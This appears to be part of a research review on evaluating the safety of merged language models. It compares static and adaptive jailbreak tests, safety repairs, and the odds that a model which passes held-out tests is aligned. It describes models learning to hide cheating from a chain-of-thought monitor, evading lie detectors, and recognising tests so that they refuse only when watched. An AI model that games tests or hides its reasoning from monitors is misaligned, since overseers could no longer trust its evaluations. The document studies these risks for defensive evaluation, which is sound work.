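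The researchers ran a static test of 400 HarmBench requests on every merge. They also ran an adaptive test, using 50 of these requests, on a subset of the merges and the three unmerged chat models. A reply counted as harmful only if two classifiers both marked it unsafe. This rule matched the researchers' own judgement on 84 of 100 sampled replies.

No search chose any of these merges by its score. The study can therefore show what a static test misses, but not whether selecting merges by a static test makes them more vulnerable. The table gives attack success rates on the 50 shared requests, with 95% confidence intervals for the adaptive test:

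| Model | Qwen2.5-7B: static | Qwen2.5-7B: adaptive | Llama-3.1-8B: static | Llama-3.1-8B: adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmerged chat model | 24% | 48% (35–61%) | 20% | 22% (13–35%) |
| Mathematics, weight 0.2 | 24% | 38% (26–52%) | 8% | 6% (2–16%) |
| Mathematics, weight 0.6 | 10% | 28% (17–42%) | 6% | 12% (6–24%) |
| Mathematics, weight 1.0 | 12% | 36% (24–50%) | 4% | 10% (4–21%) |
| Uncensored, weight 0.2 | 30% | 40% (28–54%) | 24% | 30% (19–44%) |
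| Uncensored, weight 0.6 | 52% | 54% (40–67%) | 30% | 34% (22–48%) |
| Uncensored, weight 1.0 | 66% | 58% (44–71%) | 42% | 34% (22–48%) |

At a weight of 0.6, the mathematics merges of Qwen and Llama looked about equally safe on the static test, with rates of 10% for Qwen and 6% for Llama. On the adaptive test, the rates were 28% for Qwen and 12% for Llama. Averaged over the unmerged model and the three mathematics merges, the adaptive rate was 20 percentage points higher than the static rate for Qwen and three points higher for Llama. The intervals for single models are wide because there were only 50 requests. The pooled estimate of the gap for Qwen's mathematics merges is 17 points, with an interval from 9 to 25. For Llama, every model's gap was compatible with zero.

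Qwen's unmerged chat model had an adaptive rate of 48%, higher than that of any of its mathematics merges, so merging did not create its weakness. The third chat model, Mistral-7B, was already unsafe on the static test. Rates for the unmerged model and its merges ranged from 50% to 68% on both the static and adaptive tests.

The difference between Qwen and Llama held up in further tests. With five times the computing budget, the adaptive test's attack success rate for the mathematics merges was 40% for Qwen and 12% for Llama. A different adaptive test gave lower rates, 16% for Qwen and 8% for Llama. The study's most striking figures, attack success rates of 60% to 76%, come from another test with a fixed set of prompt templates, which is harder than a plain list of requests but is not adaptive by the researchers' own definition.

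An adaptive test can find fewer failures than a static one. With the uncensored expert at full weight, the adaptive rate was eight points below the static rate for both Qwen and Llama. The adaptive test has a limited budget, so its result is a lower bound on what a determined attacker could achieve.

Which models look weak can also depend on the test. Ma and colleagues extended the comparison to three more chat models, each merged with a mathematics expert. The Gemma-2-9B merge complied with 2% of requests on the static test, 60% with the templates, and near zero on the adaptive test. Unmerged Gemma's rate with the templates was 64%, so merging did not cause this weakness either. The Phi-4-mini merge complied with 14% of requests on both the static test and the templates, but 32% on the adaptive test. A developer who ran only one of the two harder tests would have mistakenly cleared one of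 these models.

Ma and colleagues conclude that static safety does not predict robustness to attack. That fairly describes differences between chat models, but a merge search usually compares candidates built from the same model. Within Qwen's seven rows in the table, the rank correlation between static and adaptive rates is 0.94. It is 0.88 within Llama's rows, but only 0.18 within Mistral's. A static score can therefore help a search avoid clearly unsafe merges of Qwen or Llama, but it gives little indication of how often the selected merge would fail under attack.

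The high correlations come mostly from the contrast between the two experts, and both tests used the same 50 requests. These correlations are weaker evidence about the small differences that a search exploits in its later rounds. Among Llama's three mathematics merges, the one with the highest static rate had the lowest adaptive rate.

Judge errors also caused some of the static differences. Merging in the mathematics expert seemed to make Qwen and Llama safer, lowering their static rates on the full 400 requests from 20% and 17% to as low as 9% and 7%. Most of this improvement came from requests about copyrighted text, and that part disappeared when the researchers checked whether the replies reproduced the text. A search that minimised the static rate would have favoured these merges even though most of their improvement was not real.

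The researchers disclose that they changed their main claim after seeing the results. They had planned to report a general gap between static and adaptive rates only if it averaged more than 15 points, with a confidence interval that excluded 10. The gap was large for some chat models and close to zero for others, so they reported this variation between models instead. They also corrected an early estimate of about 25 points, which came from using the first requests on the list instead of a random sample. Results from several chat models support the revised claim, but it would be stronger if another group confirmed it on models chosen in advance.

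### Safety repairs under adaptive tests

Ma and colleagues also evaluated their own safety repair, SubSafe-Merge, with static and adaptive tests. They compared each chat model with a public version that had its refusals removed, and used the difference to find the directions in parameter space that affect refusal. The repair deletes the part of each task vector that lies in these directions, then merges as usual.

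For Qwen merged with the uncensored expert at a weight of 0.6, the repair lowered the static rate from 46% to 18% and the adaptive rate from 54% to 36%. For Llama, the static rate fell from 31% to 18% and the adaptive rate from 34% to 16%. Mathematics scores hardly changed. Mistral's static rate fell from 59% to 48%, but its adaptive rate stayed at about two thirds. Mistral was already weak before merging, and the repair removes only the damage that merging adds.

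These results overstate how well the method works, because the uncensored expert was made in the same way as the model that supplied the refusal directions. For a more independent test, the researchers merged Qwen with an expert whose makers had removed its refusals by further training. The repair lowered this merge's static rate from 47% to 45% and its adaptive rate from 62% to 60%. The repair had almost no effect because this expert's changes lay almost entirely outside the directions that it deletes.

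They also ran a version of SafeMERGE on the original uncensored expert. It matched their own repair on the static test and had a lower rate on the adaptive test. That advantage disappeared with the fixed templates, and they concluded that SafeMERGE had resisted one particular attack without becoming more robust in general.

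## What a passed safety test says about a model that was selected

A merged model that passes a held-out safety test may be safe, or it may be an unsafe model that the test missed. The probability that it is safe depends on the test's error rates, how many unsafe models the developer produced, and whether the test influenced how the developer made them. In 2025, Matt MacDermott argued that selecting models with a test for misalignment differs greatly from training them to pass it. The essay *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* summarises his argument and weighs it against the case for training. Here, a model is aligned if it behaves as its developers intend, even when nobody is checking, and misaligned otherwise.

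### Selecting with a test and training against it

MacDermott imagines a developer with a list of training methods, only 10% of which produce an aligned model. A test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. The developer picks a method at random, trains a model, discards it if it fails, and repeats until one passes.

Out of 1,000 such models, 100 would be aligned, and 90 of these would pass. Of the 900 misaligned models, 90 would also pass. A model that passes is therefore aligned with a probability of 90/180, or 50%, and the developer has to train 5.6 models on average to get one. In terms of odds,

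odds(aligned | pass) = [P(pass | aligned) / P(pass | misaligned)] × odds(aligned).

The fraction in square brackets is the likelihood ratio. Here it is 9, which raises the odds from 1:9 to 1:1. Discarding a model does not change the next one, so the ratio stays at 9 no matter how many models fail first.

The developer could instead change the training objective to penalize failing the test. MacDermott assumes that every misaligned model that fails has a nearby set of parameters that is just as misaligned but passes. Training can then remove the penalty by changing the parameters slightly, without changing the model's alignment. If this happens each time, all 1,000 models pass but only 100 are aligned, so a pass leaves the probability of alignment at 10%. Unlike the 50%, this figure does not follow from the assumptions alone, because it depends on the path that training takes, but MacDermott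 considers it the likely result.

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* describes experiments with mixed results on whether models trained against a monitor learn to evade it. OpenAI penalised a model during training whenever a monitor found signs of cheating on coding tasks in its written reasoning. The model learned to cheat without revealing it there. However, the monitor could not see the model's actions, so the model could easily avoid the penalty by hiding its intention. The research organisation FAR trained models with a lie detector. When the detector caught fewer than about 70% of lies, the models learned to evade it and lied more than 85% of the time. Under better conditions, such as a detector that caught over 80% of lies, they lied less than 25% of the time.

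The 50% figure also depends on optimistic assumptions. MacDermott grants that if only 1% of models are aligned, and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a pass raises the probability to 2%. Reaching 50% from 1% would take a likelihood ratio of 99. He is arguing against the view that a developer who detects misalignment must either stop or train against the detector. Selection is a third option, but it achieves little if aligned models are very rare or the test is poor.

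### The case for training on some tests

The formula for the odds can also favor training on a test over using it only for selection, because training can produce more aligned models, even though it may lower the likelihood ratio. Suppose training lowers the ratio from 9 to 1, so that a pass is no evidence of alignment, but raises the share of aligned models from 10% to 60%. The developer then ends up with an aligned model 60% of the time, compared with 50% from selection. If the share rises only to 30%, selection is better.

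The developer cannot tell these cases apart with the test used in training, because nearly every model passes it in both. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* therefore recommends using some of the available tests in training and keeping the rest for evaluation. The held-out tests are of little use, however, if they miss the same unsafe models as the tests used in training.

### What a second test adds

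Suppose the developer kept a second test out of the selection and now applies it to the 180 models that passed the first, of which 90 are aligned and 90 are misaligned. The second test has the same error rates as the first. If the two tests' errors are independent, given whether a model is aligned, 81 of the aligned models and 9 of the misaligned ones pass again, and the probability that a passing model is aligned rises from 50% to 90%. If the second test errs on exactly the same models as the first, all 180 pass again and the probability stays at 50%.

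Most pairs of tests will fall somewhere in between. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* gives the standard correction for medical tests, which adds a covariance term to the product of the two probabilities. For misaligned models it becomes

P(pass both | misaligned) = 0.1 × 0.1 + c,

where c is zero for independent tests and 0.09 for tests that always agree. Aligned models have the same correction, starting from 0.9 × 0.9. With equal correlation in both groups, the results are:

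| Correlation between the tests | Misaligned models that pass both | Probability that a model passing both is aligned |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 90% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 83% |
| 0.25 | 3.3% | 74% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 63% |
| 1 | 10.0% | 50% |

A modest correlation removes much of the benefit, since at 0.25 the second test adds 24 points instead of 40.

The errors on misaligned models matter most. Suppose the second test passes the same 90 misaligned models as the first but wrongly rejects a tenth of the aligned models that passed the first. That leaves 81 aligned models and 90 misaligned ones. The probability that a passing model is aligned falls to 47%, so a pass on both tests is slightly worse evidence of alignment than a pass on one. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) describes the same exception in medicine. A patient with two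 positive results is usually more likely to be ill than a patient with one, but this may not hold if the results are highly correlated and the correlation differs between ill and healthy people.

According to the tutorial, it is reasonable to assume that tests are independent only if they are based on different biology, such as examining tissue by eye and looking for a pathogen's genetic material. By analogy, two lists of blunt harmful requests scored by the same judge work in much the same way. A list of requests and an adaptive attack have less in common, and a test that examines the model's internal activations differs from both.

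Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show how much it can matter whether failures are correlated. Ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time will all fail in one in ten billion cases if they are independent, but in 10% of cases if they are perfectly correlated. They compared seven alignment techniques and found that the three easiest to adopt shared almost all of the weaknesses considered. Their analysis is theoretical and covers methods of building aligned models, not tests, but the same arithmetic applies to tests.

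A held-out safety test is therefore useful if it catches unsafe models that the other tests miss. New questions alone don't guarantee this. The fixed templates described earlier revealed unsafe behavior in the Gemma-2-9B merge, which had looked safe on both the static and the adaptive test.

A developer can estimate whether two tests' errors are independent before relying on them. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers*, a plan for catching misaligned models with several largely independent checks, proposes that researchers who know all the checks build a misaligned model to evade them. For merges, the developer could include an expert model that doesn't refuse harmful requests, keep the unsafe merges that pass the first test, and count how many the second test catches. If it catches 90% of them, the same share it catches of unsafe merges in general, the errors look independent. If it catches none,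 the second test adds nothing for merges of this kind. Unsafe merges that arise in other ways might behave differently.

### Where a merge search falls

A search over merge weights shares features with both of MacDermott's cases. Like selection, it uses no gradients and changes few numbers. Some small change to a misaligned model's billions of parameters may get it past the test, but a search over six or 16 merge weights can reach only a tiny part of that space. If the developer lists the merges in advance and uses the safety test only to accept or reject them, the procedure is selection in MacDermott's sense.

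A search that includes the safety score in its fitness function is closer to training, because earlier scores guide later candidates. The search can therefore move towards merges that exploit a weakness in the test. It also keeps the highest scorer, whereas MacDermott's developer accepts the first model that passes.

To see how much this could matter, take his numbers again and suppose that the search turns some of the failing candidates into passing ones without changing whether they are aligned:

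| Failing candidates that the search gets past the test | Probability that a passing candidate is aligned |
|---|---|
| 0% (pure selection) | 50% |
| 10% | 35% |
| 25% | 24% |
| 50% | 16% |
| 100% (MacDermott's training case) | 10% |

Getting even a tenth of the failures past the test does considerable damage, because misaligned models make up nearly all of the failures.

But a search can also make unsafe candidates safer, for example by giving a safety expert more weight. In the example, 810 misaligned candidates fail. If the search repaired 81 of them and disguised another 81, then 171 aligned and 171 misaligned candidates would pass, and the probability that a passing candidate is aligned would still be 50%. With these numbers, a search makes a pass more trustworthy if it repairs more candidates than it disguises, and less trustworthy if it repairs fewer.

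There is some evidence for each. The mathematics merges described earlier seemed safer mostly because of judge errors, and a search could reward merges that trigger such errors. Anthropic reports a more encouraging result from a related kind of search, in which AI systems proposed training methods to improve several safety benchmarks at once. The best methods also improved results on a held-out benchmark and in behavioural audits.

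Merges also differ from MacDermott's models in that all candidates share the same experts. If every expert in a pool has lost its refusals, there may be no safe merge to find, and every pass is then an error. Suppose that in half of all pools 20% of the merges are safe, and in the other half none are. The average is still 10%, so if the first merge tested passes, it is safe with a probability of 50%. If ten merges fail before one passes, the pool is more likely to be one with no safe merges, and the probability falls to 19%, even if the test's errors are independent from merge to merge. In MacDermott's example earlier failures don't matter, because he fixes the share of aligned models at 10%. A developer who doesn't know that share should record how many candidates failed, since a pass after many failures is weaker evidence of safety.

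### Limits of repeated selection

*Putting up Bumpers* describes a loop of this kind for whole models. Developers train a model and run several checks. If a check finds signs of misalignment, they look for the cause, return to an earlier stage of training and try again. Each round slightly favors models that pass the checks, so a model that passes after many rounds may only have learned to evade them. Anthropic suggests that thousands of rounds might be safe with many excellent and varied checks, while a handful could be too many with only two or three checks.

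The numbers used above show why the range is so wide. With two independent tests, a misaligned model passes both 1% of the time, and the chance that at least one of ten misaligned models passes both is 9.6%. With six independent tests, one misaligned model in a million passes them all, so the chance that one passes within 1,000 attempts is about 0.1%. However, 47% of aligned models fail at least one test. If all six tests err on the same models, they are no better than one test, and the chance that a misaligned model passes within ten attempts is 65%.

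These figures are for independent attempts, but developers in this loop adjust their training after each failure. *Putting up Bumpers* therefore recommends finding new checks to introduce late in the process if many rounds are needed.

In *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, Eicher (2026) simulated repeated selection in a population of models. Each model holds a set of beliefs, and each belief has one number for its effect on a fixed alignment test and another for its true value to the world. Models that do well on the test leave more copies in the next generation. A belief counts as deceptive if it improves the test score but has a negative true value.

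When test score and true value were unrelated, 25% of beliefs were deceptive at the start, by Eicher's formula, and about 35% at the end. The average true value stayed close to zero. Selection had removed both good and bad beliefs that scored poorly on the test, so the remaining harm was harder for the test to detect. When test score and true value matched perfectly, no deceptive beliefs remained.

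In another version, 10% of beliefs came from a cluster designed to be deceptive, and the final share of deceptive beliefs was 32%. The two percentages are not directly comparable, because the final figure also counts deceptive beliefs from the other clusters. Eicher then tried several remedies. Updating the test questions did not help on its own and slightly lowered the average true value. Combining new questions with random changes to the models and an evaluator that improved over time reduced the deceptive share by 8.7 percentage points. The simulation contains no language models, so it illustrates the mechanism but cannot show how strong it is in a real search.

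### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. A model with this ability could refuse harmful requests during a test and comply with them in ordinary use.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured this ability in 12 language models. They collected 413 records of models taking tests and 333 of models in real use, and asked each model which kind each record was. They scored the answers by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect discrimination. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and within each of the three commercial families the newest model scored highest.

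This is closer to an upper limit than to a measure of everyday behaviour, because the researchers asked the models directly and chose the questions that worked best for each. A model that can answer correctly when asked may never consider the matter unprompted. The records of real use also came from public sources and may differ from a company's actual traffic.

The merges discussed so far mostly use smaller models, which are worse at recognising evaluations. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested 37 open models with up to 32 billion parameters. Models with 2 billion parameters or fewer scored close to chance, and the best model scored 0.714. When the researchers varied the format of the prompts independently of their purpose, the best score fell to 0.622, and several models that had done well fell to about chance because they had mainly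 been recognising the format of benchmark questions.

Nayan and colleagues also tested whether such cues change behaviour by giving 35 models 200 harmful requests from HarmBench with different introductions. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests, 13.2% when told that a grader would assess the response, and 12.2% when the prompt described the situation as real. Compliance fell with both introductions, so either may have made the models more cautious, whether or not they thought they were being observed. These averages do not support Nayan and colleagues' description of benchmark results as an optimistic picture of how safely models behave in use, but they do show that a sentence of context can change a safety score by about five points.

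If a model's behaviour does depend on recognising tests, a held-out test helps only if the model doesn't recognise it. Suppose a merged model complies with 60% of harmful requests in real use, but recognises 95% of test prompts as tests and refuses all of those. Its measured attack success rate is 0.05 × 60%, or 3%. If the held-out prompts are just as recognisable, the rate on them is also 3%. The two results agree because the model refuses the prompts it recognises in both tests. Adding more prompts would make the 3% estimate more precise but no closer to the real rate of 60%.

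In terms of the earlier example, 90 aligned and 90 misaligned models pass the first test. Suppose 30 of those misaligned models pass because they recognise tests, while the other 60 pass through errors that are independent from test to test:

| Tests passed | Aligned if all errors are independent | Aligned if 30 models recognise every test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 90% | 69% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 70% |
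| 4 | 99.9% | 69% |

In the right-hand column, extra tests soon stop helping. The 30 models pass every test, while each new test wrongly rejects another tenth of the aligned models.

A search could make this problem worse without any model intending to deceive. If some merges respond more strongly than others to the typical wording of a safety test, their measured attack success rates will be lower, and a search that rewards low rates will favour them. Whether this happens in practice is an open question, and testing on a second list written in the same style could not settle it.

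Some developers try to remove the affected results. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes 320 automated audits per model, each of which gives the model an opportunity to misbehave. The developers dropped audits in which a judge thought the model had shown awareness of being tested. This removes only the visible cases, and a model may suspect a test without mentioning it. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues cite evidence that models without a written reasoning stage mention such suspicions less than 1% of the time. The Beam developers say that their audits do not establish how the model would behave outside scenarios it may recognise as artificial.

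A held-out test is better if the model cannot distinguish it from real use. Developers can check this by mixing the test's prompts with real conversations and asking the merged model to sort them, as in *EvalDetectBench*. If the model does no better than chance, a low attack success rate is more convincing, provided the model was trying to sort them correctly. Monitoring after release does not require imitating real use, but any failures then affect real users.
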